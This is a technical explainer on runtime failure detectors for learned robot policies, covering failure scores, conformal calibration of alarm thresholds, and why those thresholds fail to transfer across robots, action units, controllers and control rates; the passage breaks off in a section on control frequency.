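# Why robot failure-detection thresholds do not transfer between robots, cameras and control rates

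## Failure scores, alarm thresholds and what happens when the robot changes

A runtime failure detector is software that runs alongside a robot's control policy and raises an alarm when the robot seems to be failing at its task. Most recent detectors for learned policies have two parts. One computes a failure score during the attempt, a number that is higher when failure looks more likely, and the other compares that score with a threshold. After an alarm, the robot may stop, back up or hand control to a person. Engineers choose the threshold from recorded runs so that only a small share of successful attempts, often 5 or 10%, sets off an alarm. They nearly always record those runs on the robot that will later use the detector, and few people have tested whether the threshold still works on a different robot.

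These robot policies are neural networks that learn, mostly by imitating human demonstrations, to turn camera images and joint readings into motor commands. A vision-language-action (VLA) model also takes instructions in ordinary language, so one network can attempt many tasks. According to Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, open-ended variability, shifts away from the training conditions and compounding errors undermine such policies outside the laboratory. *SAFE* (2025), which presents a failure detector for VLA models, puts their success rate as high as 80 to 90% on tasks they trained on and at 30 to 60% on new ones.

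Some of these models are also cross-embodiment policies, which are trained on or run on several robots. A robot's embodiment is its body and controller, including the arm, the gripper, the joints, and the way commands become motion. Its sensor setup, which includes its cameras, can change even when the body does not. Even if one policy can serve several robots, one detector with a single threshold may not work for all of them.

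*The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) calls the obstacle to such reuse the embodiment gap. The gap arises when models, representations or data shared by several robots must become executable actions that fit one target robot's body and control system. A problem belongs to the gap if the transfer leaves extra work to do on that robot. Two arms may both accept commands for moving the hand through space, but the same commanded displacement can produce different physical behavior because a different gripper or base changes how the robot makes contact and recovers from errors. The survey treats new lighting on the same robot as ordinary domain shift instead. This distinction matters less for a failure detector, since its score can move for either reason. Three of the researchers also sorted 21 systems and groups of methods by the kind of work that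 mainly remains on a new robot. They placed none in the safety and recovery category, where moving a failure detector would belong.

### What the scores measure

A rollout is one recorded attempt at a task, from the start to success, failure or timeout. During a rollout, the policy usually predicts an action chunk, a sequence of future actions, in a single call. The robot executes all or part of the chunk, then calls the policy again. If the policy predicts sixteen actions and the robot executes eight, the next call predicts actions for the remaining eight time steps a second time.

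Action-consistency scores use the overlap between successive action chunks. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced Sentinel, a detector based on the idea that a policy in familiar conditions should keep predicting similar actions for the same moment. The policies it monitors are generative, so one camera image can yield many different chunks. Sentinel therefore samples a batch of chunks at each call, computes a statistical distance between the predicted actions in this batch and the previous one where they overlap, and adds up these distances over the rollout. The running total picks up slight but persistent jitter that a check of single steps might miss, but it also depends on the number of policy calls. A policy that smoothly and consistently does the wrong thing gets a low score, so Sentinel runs a second detector for those failures,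 a vision-language model that judges from video whether the task is progressing.

Novelty and density scores measure how far the robot's current observations are from those in successful runs. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares several under the name FAIL-Detect. The paper's own score, logpZO, uses a flow model, a network trained to map observations from successful demonstrations to standard Gaussian noise. Familiar observations map close to the center of the noise distribution and unfamiliar ones map far from it, so the squared distance from the center serves as the failure score. The other strong performer was random network distillation, in which one network is trained on successful data to imitate the outputs of another with random, frozen weights. Where the imitation is poor, the input is probably new. Neither method needs examples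 of failure, and both are fast. On one simulated task, logpZO took 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 seconds for Sentinel's consistency score with 256 sampled predictions.

A detector that treats every unfamiliar scene as a failure will raise false alarms whenever the policy copes with one. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a detector called FIPER, which uses two scores. The first is a random-network novelty score, computed on the policy's internal encoding of the observation. The second is the entropy of the sampled action chunks, which FIPER calculates by sorting the predicted hand positions into bins and measuring how widely they scatter across them. FIPER sums each score over a short sliding window and raises an alarm only while both sums exceed their thresholds.

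Learned probes are the most direct approach because they train on rollout outcomes. The detector in *SAFE* feeds hidden features from a VLA model's last layer into a small network trained on successful and failed rollouts from many tasks. One version scores each step between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores, so the total can grow for as long as the rollout lasts. Another uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, and its score stays between 0 and 1 throughout. The probe adds less than a millisecond per call, but it ties the detector to one model's features. In a simulated benchmark with two robots, each robot had its own trained copy of the policy with a different feature space, so the team trained and evaluated a separate detector for each. The paper lists as a limitation that it is unclear how well such detectors generalize across embodiments.

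Few of these failure scores have a natural unit. A consistency score is a sum of distances between batches of actions, so its scale depends on the scale of the actions. A logpZO score is a squared length in a space that depends on the image encoder. The recurrent probe's output looks like a probability, but it is reliable only to the extent that the new rollouts resemble its training data. A score of 40 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the usual scores of successful recorded rollouts.

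### From recorded rollouts to a threshold

All four detectors set their thresholds by conformal calibration, which uses only the rank order of recorded scores. Calibrating a constant threshold takes a few steps.

1. Run the policy and keep $n$ successful rollouts that played no part in training the detector.
2. For each rollout, record the highest score it reached at any time.
3. Sort these $n$ maxima from smallest to largest.
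4. Choose the false-alarm rate $\alpha$ to tolerate, and compute the rank $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. Use the $k$-th smallest maximum as the threshold.

With 50 rollouts and $\alpha$ = 10%, the rank is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, which rounds up to 46. The threshold is the 46th smallest maximum, and four of the fifty calibration rollouts lie above it. (With very few rollouts $k$ can exceed $n$, and then no finite threshold carries the guarantee.)

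Step 2 takes the maximum because the detector checks the score dozens or hundreds of times per rollout, and each check could raise a false alarm. A rollout triggers an alarm at some point exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so comparing that one score with the threshold covers the whole rollout. Agia and colleagues get the same result from the final score alone, because their score is a running total of distances and never decreases.

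The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the calibration rollouts and the new rollout together would not change their joint distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the general theory. If a new successful rollout is exchangeable with the $n$ old ones, its maximum score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. It therefore falls at or below the threshold with probability at least $k/(n+1)$, and $k$ is chosen to make this at least $1-\alpha$. In the example, the probability is 46/51, or 90.2%, so the expected false-alarm rate is 9.8%. The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the score distribution and however poor the score, so even a detector that drew its scores at random would have it.

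A constant threshold is wasteful when scores follow a pattern over time. If successful rollouts tend to score high while the gripper closes and low elsewhere, a threshold that tolerates the grasp will be slack for the rest of the task. Xu and colleagues therefore use a band that varies over the rollout, and *SAFE* adopts their construction. It splits the successful rollouts into two groups. The first group supplies an average score curve $\mu_t$ and a function $s_t$, which sets how much room the band leaves at each time $t$. For every rollout $j$ in the second group, the procedure then finds the largest scaled excursion above the average curve,

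$$D_j = \max_t \frac{\text{score}_j(t) - \mu_t}{s_t},$$

and takes a high quantile $h$ of these excursions, chosen by rank as before. The threshold at time $t$ is $\mu_t + h\,s_t$. Since $D_j$ is again a maximum over the whole rollout, the guarantee again covers the whole rollout. In the simplest case $s_t$ is constant and the band is the average curve plus a fixed margin. The adaptive option widens the band at times when ordinary successful rollouts differ more from one another.

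The choice of threshold rule affects both how many failures are caught and how many successful rollouts trigger false alarms. Römer and colleagues ran FIPER with three rules and averaged the results over nominal false-alarm rates from 1 to 10%. The constant threshold caught 59% of failures and gave false alarms on 13% of successful rollouts. The band caught 72% and gave false alarms on 16%. A looser rule, which treats each moment separately and takes no maximum over time, caught 91% and gave false alarms on 35%. This looser rule did best on their main metric, which rewards early detection, and they used it for their headline results, though they state that the guarantee does not apply to it.

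Even the two rules backed by a proof exceeded the nominal average of 5.5%. The experiment departed from the assumptions in two ways, so this result does not contradict the proof. The test rollouts included deliberately altered scenes, and the team used one set of rollouts both to train the novelty network and to set the thresholds.

### What the calibration leaves out

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set can give a higher or lower false-alarm rate. For 50 rollouts at $\alpha$ = 10%, standard results for continuous scores give the true false-alarm rate a mean of 9.8% and a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. An engineer who calibrates once might well get a rate of 6% or 14% and have no way to tell from the calibration data alone. Agia and colleagues mention this as one reason their measured rates do not exactly match the nominal one.

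Calibration uses only successful rollouts, so it places no limit on the miss rate, the share of failed rollouts that never trigger an alarm, which is a bigger omission. Agia and colleagues state this in their derivation and add that the guarantee also does not cover successes under changed conditions. Bounding the miss rate would require calibrating on failed rollouts or making assumptions about what failures look like.

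Another robot is one such changed condition. Its rollouts come from a different process, and the ranking argument doesn't connect its scores to the old ones. None of the four papers tests one robot's threshold on another, since each calibrates separately for its own setting. They do test milder changes on the same robot, and these tests are informative because a change of robot is usually likely to be harder.

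*SAFE* calibrated its bands on familiar tasks and applied them to new ones. In two of five benchmarks, the share of successes without a false alarm stayed close to the nominal level. In the other three it fell below that level, and none of the competing scores held the nominal level across all five. These results come from a single random split of the tasks. In simulation, Xu and colleagues raised a camera by 10 centimeters partway through the rollout, and bands from the undisturbed setting still worked well. On a real two-armed robot, they either crumpled the towel it had to fold and added a distracting object, or swapped the towel for one of a new color. Most scores did worse with the old bands after these changes, and in some cases the detector flagged nearly every rollout, including successes.

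Xu and colleagues suggest that some of those false alarms were partly justified, because the successful attempts in altered scenes were often slow and jerky and perhaps ought to count as failures. This is a fair point about labels, and it will apply to any new robot that completes its tasks clumsily. Even so, the threshold did not give an operator the 5% false-alarm rate they had asked for on completed tasks.

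The same change of scene can make one failure score's threshold useless and barely affect another's. Agia and colleagues tested this in a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box. When they changed the box's size and proportions, the policy's success rate fell from 91 to 41%. Three of the detectors they tested measure how far the encoding of the current scene lies from those of successful rollouts. With the original boxes, these detectors gave no alarm on 95 to 98% of successful rollouts, but with the altered boxes all three gave an alarm on every success. Sentinel's consistency score gave no alarm on 94% of successes with the original boxes and 93% with the altered ones.

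### A fixed threshold after the scores move

A made-up example shows how this happens. Suppose that on the original robot, the maximum scores of successful and failed rollouts are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for successes and mean 2 for failures. With plenty of calibration data and $\alpha$ = 10%, the threshold is 1.28, so 90% of successes raise no alarm and 76% of failures do. Now suppose we move the detector to another robot without changing the threshold.

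If scores from successful episodes rise by half a standard deviation, false alarms more than double, from 10% to 22%. If the mean stays the same but the standard deviation doubles, they rise to 26%. A different action scale or a slightly longer episode could be enough to cause either change.

A downward shift in scores is harder to notice. If the scores in both groups drop by 1, false alarms fall to 1%, which looks like an improvement, but detection falls from 76% to 39%. Operators notice false alarms because each one interrupts the work, but nothing alerts them to a missed failure. If a detector raises fewer alarms on a new robot, the robot may be behaving well or the detector may have stopped working, and operators can't tell which from the alarm count.

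The table collects these cases. In every row except the last, failure scores are assumed to change in the same way as success scores. Ranking (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Change on the new robot | False alarms at 1.28 | Failures caught at 1.28 | Ranking (AUROC) | Threshold that restores 10% and 76% |
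|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 76% | 0.92 | 1.28 |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 22% | 89% | 0.92 | 1.78 |
| All scores double | 26% | 91% | 0.92 | 2.56 |
| All scores fall by 1 | 1% | 39% | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Only failures change: their mean falls from 2 to 0.5 | 10% | 22% | 0.64 | None |

The first three changes shift or stretch the scores but keep their order. Every failure that outranked a given success still does, so the ranking quality stays at 0.92 and a different threshold restores the original performance exactly. This is threshold damage, and it includes any distortion, however uneven, that applies the same increasing function to the scores of successes and failures.

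The last row shows ranking damage. Failures now score much more like successes, and the order of the scores has changed, so no threshold restores the old combination of detection and false-alarm rates. Catching 76% of failures again requires lowering the threshold to about −0.22, which raises false alarms on about 59% of successes. This damage is easy to miss because the success scores have not changed. At the original threshold, the false-alarm rate is still 10%, as calibrated. The damage appears only in failed rollouts, so an engineer who collected a thousand successful ones on the new robot would find nothing wrong.

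Scores can shift and lose their order at the same time, and published results often leave open which happened. In the box-closing test, the scene-distance detectors flagged every success as well as every failure. All the scores may have risen above the threshold with their order intact, in which case a higher threshold would have helped. Or the scores may also have stopped ranking failures above successes. Distinguishing these cases requires the ranking on the new rollouts, because the rates of flagged failures and successes at a single threshold don't show how the scores were ordered.

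*SAFE* does report rankings, and they show that the order can suffer with no change of robot at all. On a real Franka arm, a common research robot, its best probe scored 0.87 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new ones. Agia and colleagues found a detector that had gone quiet. In a simulated task where the robots had to cover an object, they moved the object to positions outside the training data, and the policy failed 97% of the time. Sentinel's consistency score raised no false alarms there and caught 9% of the failures. The policy was misplacing the cover smoothly and consistently, which this score cannot register. (With a 3% success rate, the clean false-alarm record rests on very few rollouts.)

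### How bad the false alarms can get

For false alarms, at least, there is a general limit. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. "The maximum score exceeds the threshold" is one such event. Write $P$ for the distribution of success scores on the original robot and $Q$ for the distribution on the new one. Then for any threshold $\gamma$,

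$$Q(\text{score} > \gamma) \le P(\text{score} > \gamma) + d_{TV}(P, Q).$$

After averaging over calibration sets, the first term on the right is at most $\alpha$. The false-alarm rate on the new robot can therefore exceed the promised rate by at most the total variation distance between the two success-score distributions. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives a short proof of this bound for a shift from one distribution to another. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) derived a more general version, a weighted sum with one distance for each calibration point, so that an engineer can give less weight to points that probably differ from the new case.

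The distance is measured between scores, so it could be small even if the two robots' images have nothing in common, as long as the maximum scores of their successful rollouts have similar distributions. A well-designed score or a well-chosen rescaling might make those distributions more similar.

In the example, a rise of 0.5 gives a total variation distance of 0.20, while the actual excess is 12 percentage points. Doubling the spread gives a distance of 0.32, so the bound is twice the actual excess of 16 points. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives a generally tighter bound based on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution curves. An alarm depends only on whether a score is above a cutoff, and this distance covers only events of that form. For the doubled spread, it is 0.16, almost the same as the actual excess.

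Using either bound requires some knowledge of $Q$. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls it impractical to estimate the total variation distance without the densities of both distributions, and a robot that has never run the task has no scores to use for any estimate. The bound also applies only to successful rollouts. The same inequality limits how far the detection rate can fall if $P$ and $Q$ are replaced with the two robots' distributions of scores from failed rollouts, but measuring those distributions requires letting both robots fail often enough.

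## Action units, scales and controllers

Robots can do the same job with very different numbers in their commands. One arm takes hand displacements in meters, another takes joint angles in radians, and a simulated pusher takes positions in pixels. A failure score computed from these numbers therefore differs between robots, even if they do the job equally well. An engineer can often predict much of the difference with arithmetic before running the new robot.

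### Two action scores and how they scale

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, built a failure detector that uses only the policy's action chunks, with no images and no access to the network's internals. It computes two numbers at each policy call. Suppose each call predicts $H$ future actions, the robot executes the first $s$ of them before the next call, and each action consists of $D$ numbers. Write $p_t(k)$ for the action that the call at time $t$ predicts for time $k$. Temporal Consistency Error (TCE) is the mean squared difference between two successive chunks where they overlap:

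$$\text{TCE}_t = \frac{1}{D\,(H-s)}\sum_{k=t}^{t+H-s-1}\left\|p_t(k)-p_{t-s}(k)\right\|^2$$

Action Chunk Magnitude (ACM) is the length of the newest chunk, treated as one long vector:

$$\text{ACM}_t=\sqrt{\sum_{k=t}^{t+H-1}\left\|p_t(k)\right\|^2}$$

A high TCE means the policy keeps revising its plan. Sentinel's consistency score measures much the same thing, but TCE needs only one predicted chunk per call. A high ACM means large commands, which, according to Huang and colleagues, often come shortly before a failure.

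A change of units or controller can multiply every action by a constant $a$. Switching from meters to millimeters gives $a = 1000$, and a controller that needs commands twice as large for the same motion gives $a = 2$. ACM grows by a factor of $a$, because the constant factors out of the norm. TCE grows by $a^2$, because it squares the differences. Differential entropy, the average of minus the log density, rises by $D \ln a$, because stretching a $D$-dimensional distribution by $a$ spreads the same probability over $a^D$ times the volume and so divides the density by $a^D$. Doubling the actions adds 4.9 nats (units of entropy with natural logarithms) for an action of seven numbers and 9.7 for fourteen. If the entropy covers a whole chunk, $H \times D$ replaces $D$.

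If the bins keep a fixed width, doubling the values of the three position coordinates raises FIPER's binned entropy by at most about 2.1 nats. The entropy stops rising once nearly every sample is in its own bin, because the entropy of $n$ samples cannot exceed $\ln n$.

Except near that ceiling, multiplying all actions by a constant factor $a$ does not change how the scores rank the rollouts, so only the threshold becomes wrong. Anyone who knows $a$ can correct for it by multiplying the ACM threshold by $a$ or the TCE threshold by $a^2$, or by adding $D \ln a$ to the entropy threshold. If the actions double and the TCE threshold is left unchanged, the effect is the same as cutting the threshold to a quarter on the original robot.

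Some distances between chunks are less sensitive to scale but may rank rollouts less well. Huang and colleagues compared squared error with an entropy measure and with maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel-based distance. With a fixed kernel width, this distance levels off for large differences, so a change of units can compress rollouts' scores near the maximum. On unseen tasks in a simulated kitchen, the full detector's AUROC over the first quarter of the rollout was 0.72 with squared error, 0.66 with the kernel distance and 0.63 with entropy. Squared error ranked rollouts best, but its threshold changes with the square of the action scale.

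ActProbe does not compare TCE or ACM with a threshold directly. It standardizes both, subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, and feeds them to a small recurrent network that outputs a failure probability. This can make a harmless rescaling more serious. Suppose ACM averages 10 on the original robot with a standard deviation of 2, and the new robot's commands are twice as large. If the detector keeps its old statistics, the new average of 20 enters the network five standard deviations above the old one. The network has seen few such inputs or none, and nothing guarantees that its output will keep successes and failures in order. (Huang and colleagues did move the detector from a simulated arm to a real humanoid.)

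The number of joints $D$ and the chunk length $H$ also affect the thresholds. TCE averages over both, so its typical size need not change with either. Averaging more numbers usually makes TCE vary less, though, which can still move the high quantile that sets the threshold. ACM does not average, so if the individual numbers have a typical size $r$, ACM is about $r\sqrt{HD}$. A policy with 50-step chunks therefore has an ACM about 2.2 times that of a policy with 10-step chunks and equally large commands.

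Chunk length can change what TCE measures. OpenVLA, an open VLA model, predicts one action per call. Because its successive predictions never overlap, Huang and colleagues instead use the squared difference between consecutive actions, divided by $D$. An arm that speeds up smoothly gets a positive score under this version, even though the policy has not revised any prediction. A policy that predicts long chunks and always executes them in full also has no overlap, so the usual TCE formula divides by zero.

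### What the numbers in an action stand for

Real robots' actions rarely differ by one constant factor. *UniLAP* (Yao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adapted one policy to several bodies with different action formats. For the WidowX and Google robot arms, an action is seven numbers describing a change in the hand's pose and the state of the gripper. For the GR1 humanoid, it is 29 joint values. An xArm7 takes seven joint displacements plus an absolute gripper command, and a pair of human hands takes 48 numbers. Doubling every action value would raise the entropy by 4.9 nats on the WidowX and by 20.1 nats on the humanoid.

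The same formula also measures different things for relative and absolute actions. A relative action is a displacement, so ACM measures how far the robot plans to move. An absolute action is a target position, so ACM measures the target's distance from the origin of the coordinate system. With absolute actions, a motionless arm with its hand far from the base therefore has a higher ACM than an arm moving quickly near the base.

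TCE avoids that problem because a shift of the origin cancels in the difference, but it can miss a change of path when actions are relative. If the policy replaces its planned path with a parallel one 2 centimeters to the left, absolute targets differ by 2 centimeters at every overlapping step. Relative actions are displacements, which are identical along the two paths, so TCE is zero wherever the paths run parallel.

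An action can also mix units. The WidowX data used to train OpenVLA contain hand displacements of about a centimeter per axis, rotations of a few hundredths of a radian and a gripper value between 0 and 1. The stored means and standard deviations imply that the gripper value accounts for about 99% of the mean squared length of a raw action. ACM computed on these raw commands would therefore mostly reflect the gripper's state.

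Scaling action dimensions by different factors can change how rollouts rank, whereas scaling them all by the same factor cannot. Suppose successive plans disagree by 2 units of translation in one rollout and by 1 unit of rotation in another, giving squared errors of 4 and 1. On a second robot whose translation commands are half as large and whose rotation commands are three times as large, the same behavior gives 1 and 9. The second rollout now ranks above the first, and changing the threshold cannot restore the original order.

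Joint commands are even harder to convert. A turn of 0.05 radians at the shoulder of an arm stretched out 80 centimeters moves the hand by 4 centimeters, while the same turn at a joint 10 centimeters from the fingertips moves them by half a centimeter. The factor also changes as the arm bends, so a fixed table of constants can't convert joint disagreement into hand disagreement.

### Action normalizers

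Policies that learn from several robots already have to deal with unequal scales, and most use an action normalizer, a set of stored statistics that rescales each robot's actions to a common range. Yao and colleagues use a common version. For each dimension of the action they take the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data, $q_{01}$ and $q_{99}$, and compute

$$u = \text{clip}\left(\frac{2\,(x-q_{01})}{q_{99}-q_{01}}-1,\; -1,\; 1\right)$$

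The clip function sets values below −1 to −1 and values above 1 to 1. The percentiles are computed separately for each training dataset. Software applies the formula in reverse to drive the robot.

*OpenVLA* (2024) divides the same percentile interval into 256 equal bins, and the model predicts a bin for each action dimension. An earlier model used the minimum and maximum, which lets a few outliers widen the bins. In the statistics stored with OpenVLA checkpoints, the first hand coordinate in the Dobb-E dataset ranges from −5.7 to 38.6, but its percentiles are only −0.011 and 0.010. Bins spread over the full range would each be 0.17 wide, so nearly every ordinary command would fall into the same one or two bins.

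OpenVLA checkpoints hold a separate entry for each training dataset, and the user picks one by its key. The example on the OpenVLA model card uses the key for BridgeData V2, which comes from the WidowX arm. The same normalized output becomes a different motion under another key. The table shows this for the first hand coordinate of the WidowX and of the Google robot, whose dataset is called Fractal, assuming that both datasets use meters.

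| First hand coordinate | WidowX | Google robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 99th percentile | −0.029 to 0.028 | −0.225 to 0.178 |
| Width of one of 256 bins | 0.2 mm | 1.6 mm |
| Two plans disagree by 1 cm: squared difference in meters | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| The same 1 cm after normalization | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Squared difference after normalization | 0.123 | 0.0025 |
| Disagreement that gives 0.123 | 1.0 cm | 7.1 cm |

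On the WidowX, a threshold of 0.123 raises an alarm once the plans differ by more than 1 centimeter along this axis. On the Google robot, the same threshold raises no alarm until they differ by more than 7 centimeters. Conversely, a threshold that corresponds to 1 centimeter on the Google robot would raise an alarm at 1.4 millimeters on the WidowX. The two scores agree in meters, so the normalizer creates the mismatch here.

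Normalized disagreement, measured as a fraction of a typical move, may be a better sign of trouble than disagreement in centimeters. The Google robot makes larger moves per command than the WidowX, partly because it receives 3 commands a second and the WidowX receives 5, and a centimeter matters less within a large move. The normalized commands have a standard deviation of 0.34 on both robots, so by that measure normalization puts them on the same scale. But the standard deviation is 0.58 for a dataset from a UR5 arm, so the normalized squares there are nearly three times as large.

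Normalized scores also depend on how varied the training data were, because the formula divides by their range. Suppose one arm is trained only on slow insertions, with commands within 5 millimeters either way, and an identical arm is also trained on sweeping motions, with commands up to 20 millimeters either way. A disagreement of 1 millimeter becomes 0.2 on the first arm and 0.05 on the second, so the squared errors differ by a factor of 16. Adding demonstrations with larger motions and recomputing the statistics would therefore shift a robot's scores even if its hardware stayed the same.

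Clipping adds another distortion because OpenVLA cannot output a command beyond the last bin, which limits the difference between two plans to 2 in any normalized dimension. If the oversized corrections that precede a failure hit this limit, differences in their size no longer affect ACM. A dimension that a robot seldom uses can be lost entirely. The data for a FANUC arm contain turns of up to 0.035 radians in one rotation, but both stored percentiles for that rotation are zero, so reversing the formula gives zero whatever the policy predicts.

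A detector therefore needs to read actions at the same point every time. If it reads them before decoding, it receives normalized numbers and cannot detect that the wrong key was used for decoding, at least until the robot's odd motion appears in the camera images. Reading them after decoding gives it values in physical units, which differ in scale.

### Jerk in pixels and in joint positions

*How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) reports values for several action scores on two simulated robots, measured over 450 episodes of three policies. VQ-BeT, which picks actions from a learned set of discrete codes, and Diffusion Policy, which refines random noise into a smooth path, each ran 200 episodes on PushT. In this task, a pusher moves a T-shaped block onto a target outline, and each action is two coordinates between 0 and 512 pixels. ACT, which predicts chunks of continuous actions, ran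 50 episodes on ALOHA, a two-armed robot with 14 joints that passes a cube from one hand to the other. The three policies' success rates ranged from 56 to 62%.

On PushT, mean jerk (the root mean square of the third derivative of the actions) was 8.0 for Diffusion Policy and 21.6 for VQ-BeT, while for ACT on ALOHA it was 0.054. The PushT values are 150 to 400 times larger, so no single threshold could serve both robots. A jerk limit set near the PushT values would never produce an alarm on ALOHA. Gupta also notes that a common hand-picked velocity limit of 0.05 clips a significant share of expert actions. The limit used for PushT was 30 pixels per step.

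The study reports how well each monitor separates failures from successes, on 100 episodes per policy for PushT and 50 for ALOHA. The last column of the table adds the effect of doubling all actions, derived from each monitor's definition.

| Monitor | VQ-BeT (PushT) | Diffusion Policy (PushT) | ACT (ALOHA) | If all actions double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction reversals | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 | No change |
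| Jerk | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 | Doubles |
| Total variation (summed changes) | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.75 | Doubles |
| Momentum coherence (similar direction of successive changes) | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.71 | No change |
| Share of energy at low frequencies | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.74 | No change |
| Velocity violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 | Rise at a fixed limit |
| Stalling | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 | Falls at a fixed limit |

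The reversal rate did best for every policy. Gupta defines it as the share of time steps and joints at which the action changes sign. PushT coordinates are never negative, so Gupta presumably means the sign of the change in the action. Multiplying any joint's commands by a positive constant doesn't alter the number of sign changes, so the rate doesn't depend on the units. Its threshold could still fail to transfer, because a new controller or a noisier policy may reverse direction more often in successful runs. Gupta doesn't report the rates for successful episodes, so we can't tell from the study whether this happens.

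Jerk performs worse. On PushT, it ranks VQ-BeT's failures well but scores 0.41 on Diffusion Policy's (95% interval 0.30 to 0.54). Both policies had the same task, units, starting seeds and success criterion, so the difference comes from the policies, and fixing the units would not make jerk useful for Diffusion Policy.

Gupta reads the three jerk values as a gradient from discrete to continuous policies, with ACT in the middle, and attributes it to how each policy generates actions. The evidence for ACT's place is thin because ACT differs from the other two in task, units, number of joints and robot, and Gupta concedes that dimensionality partly confounds the comparison. The change from pixels to joint positions surely explains much of the drop from 8.0 to 0.054, but these data are not enough to separate the effects of units, task and policy. A cleaner test would run all three policies on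 both robots.

Gupta's description of how the policies fail also goes further than the data support. It contrasts VQ-BeT's jerky failures with smooth but stalled ones for Diffusion Policy. Diffusion Policy had 117 stalled steps and VQ-BeT had one, but 117 is very few across 200 episodes of up to 300 steps each, and the stall monitor ranked failures no better than chance.

### The same command on a different controller

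Two robots that share a command format may still move differently in response to the same command. *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (Hwang, Seo and Won, 2026) measures how this affects task success. It tests five released policies with their weights unchanged, changing one part of the simulated robot at a time, including the gripper, the arm and the cameras. The tasks come from LIBERO, a simulated tabletop benchmark, and each main test has 120 episodes.

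Four of the policies output relative hand movements. π0.5 predicts 50 at a time, GR00T N1.7 predicts 16, τ0-VLA predicts 10 and executes 8, and OpenVLA predicts one. X-VLA outputs absolute hand targets in chunks of 30. Hwang and colleagues made two changes that affect only how commands become motion. One scaled the controller's gain, which sets how strongly the arm responds to a command. The other rotated the robot's base frame about the vertical axis, so a command to move straight ahead moves the hand at an angle.

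| Successes out of 120 | X-VLA | π0.5 | OpenVLA | GR00T N1.7 | τ0-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original robot | 116 | 108 | 96 | 113 | 116 |
| Half the controller gain | 117 | 23 | 82 | 104 | 115 |
| Base frame rotated by 15° | 114 | 25 | 18 | 55 | 74 |
| Rotated by 15°, with response matching | n/a | 110 | 87 | 113 | 114 |

Neither change affects X-VLA much, because its actions are absolute targets that stay at the same point in space, and a sluggish arm keeps moving toward them. A relative action starts from wherever the last one ended, so errors accumulate until the policy receives a new observation, which for π0.5 happens every 50 steps. When Hwang and colleagues had π0.5 execute only 10 actions per chunk, it succeeded in 109 of 120 episodes at half gain. More frequent replanning helped less with rotation, because shorter movements still go in the wrong direction. π0.5 succeeded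 in 83 episodes at 15° and only 29 at 30°.

Response matching, their correction for relative actions, measures how the new robot responds and adjusts the commands to suit. It takes a few steps.

1. Send six small test commands from the same starting position, one forward and one backward along each of the three axes, and hold each for ten control steps. The size of each command is the standard deviation of that action in the policy's normalizer.
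2. Record how far the hand moves each time, and fit a 3 × 3 matrix $M$ that maps commands to displacements.
3. Do the same once on the original robot to get $M_0$.
4. Replace each translation command $a_t$ with $C a_t$, where $C = M^{-1}M_0$.

The new robot then moves by $M C a_t = M_0 a_t$, which is the original response. If the arm moves half as far, $C$ doubles the commands, and if the frame has turned by 15°, $C$ turns them back. At 15°, the correction raised π0.5's successes from 25 to 110, close to the 108 it achieves when the software is given the exact angle and inverts the rotation. At 30°, successes rose from 3 to 110.

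Gain errors were harder to correct. At half gain, response matching alone raised π0.5 from 23 to 80, and adding shorter execution raised it to 117. The method corrects the frame of rotation commands but not their gain, which may explain part of the shortfall. It also requires access to the original robot for $M_0$, and Hwang and colleagues tested it only in simulation, for rotations up to 30° and gains from 0.5 to 1.5 times the original.

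These experiments measure task success, not failure scores, so any effect on a detector is an inference. At half gain, response matching roughly doubles the translation commands. If a detector reads the commands after this correction, the translation part of its squared error would roughly quadruple. A pure rotation changes the direction of the translation commands but not their length. A detector that reads the policy's output before the correction would not be affected by either correction.

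Scores can probably shift even when the success rate barely changes. τ0-VLA completed 115 of 120 episodes at half gain, one fewer than on the original robot, but its hand still had to travel the same distances. If each relative command moves the hand less far, the policy must send larger commands or more of them. Larger commands raise ACM, and more commands lengthen the rollout and raise running totals such as Sentinel's. The old threshold would then produce extra false alarms on a robot that works almost as well as before. X-VLA's absolute targets need not grow, so the same controller change might leave its ACM unchanged.

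## Control frequency, action chunks and episode length

Changing the timing can invalidate a threshold even if the arm, the units and the hand's path stay the same. The control frequency determines how far the hand moves between commands and often how many times the detector compares the score with the threshold. Robots that work at different speeds also reach the same part of a task at different times.

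Common robots differ more than tenfold in control frequency. *Frequency-Aware Flow Matching for Continuous and Consistent Robotic Action Generation* (2026) reports commands at 3 Hz in the Google robot data recorded for the RT-1 policy and at 50 Hz in data from ALOHA. The simulated arm in LIBERO runs at 20 Hz (Cui, Wang and colleagues, *LIBERO-RIG*, 2026). *SAIL* (2025) also records demonstrations on a UR5 arm at 20 Hz, and the humanoid arm in *FreeSpeed* (2026) takes commands at 30 Hz.

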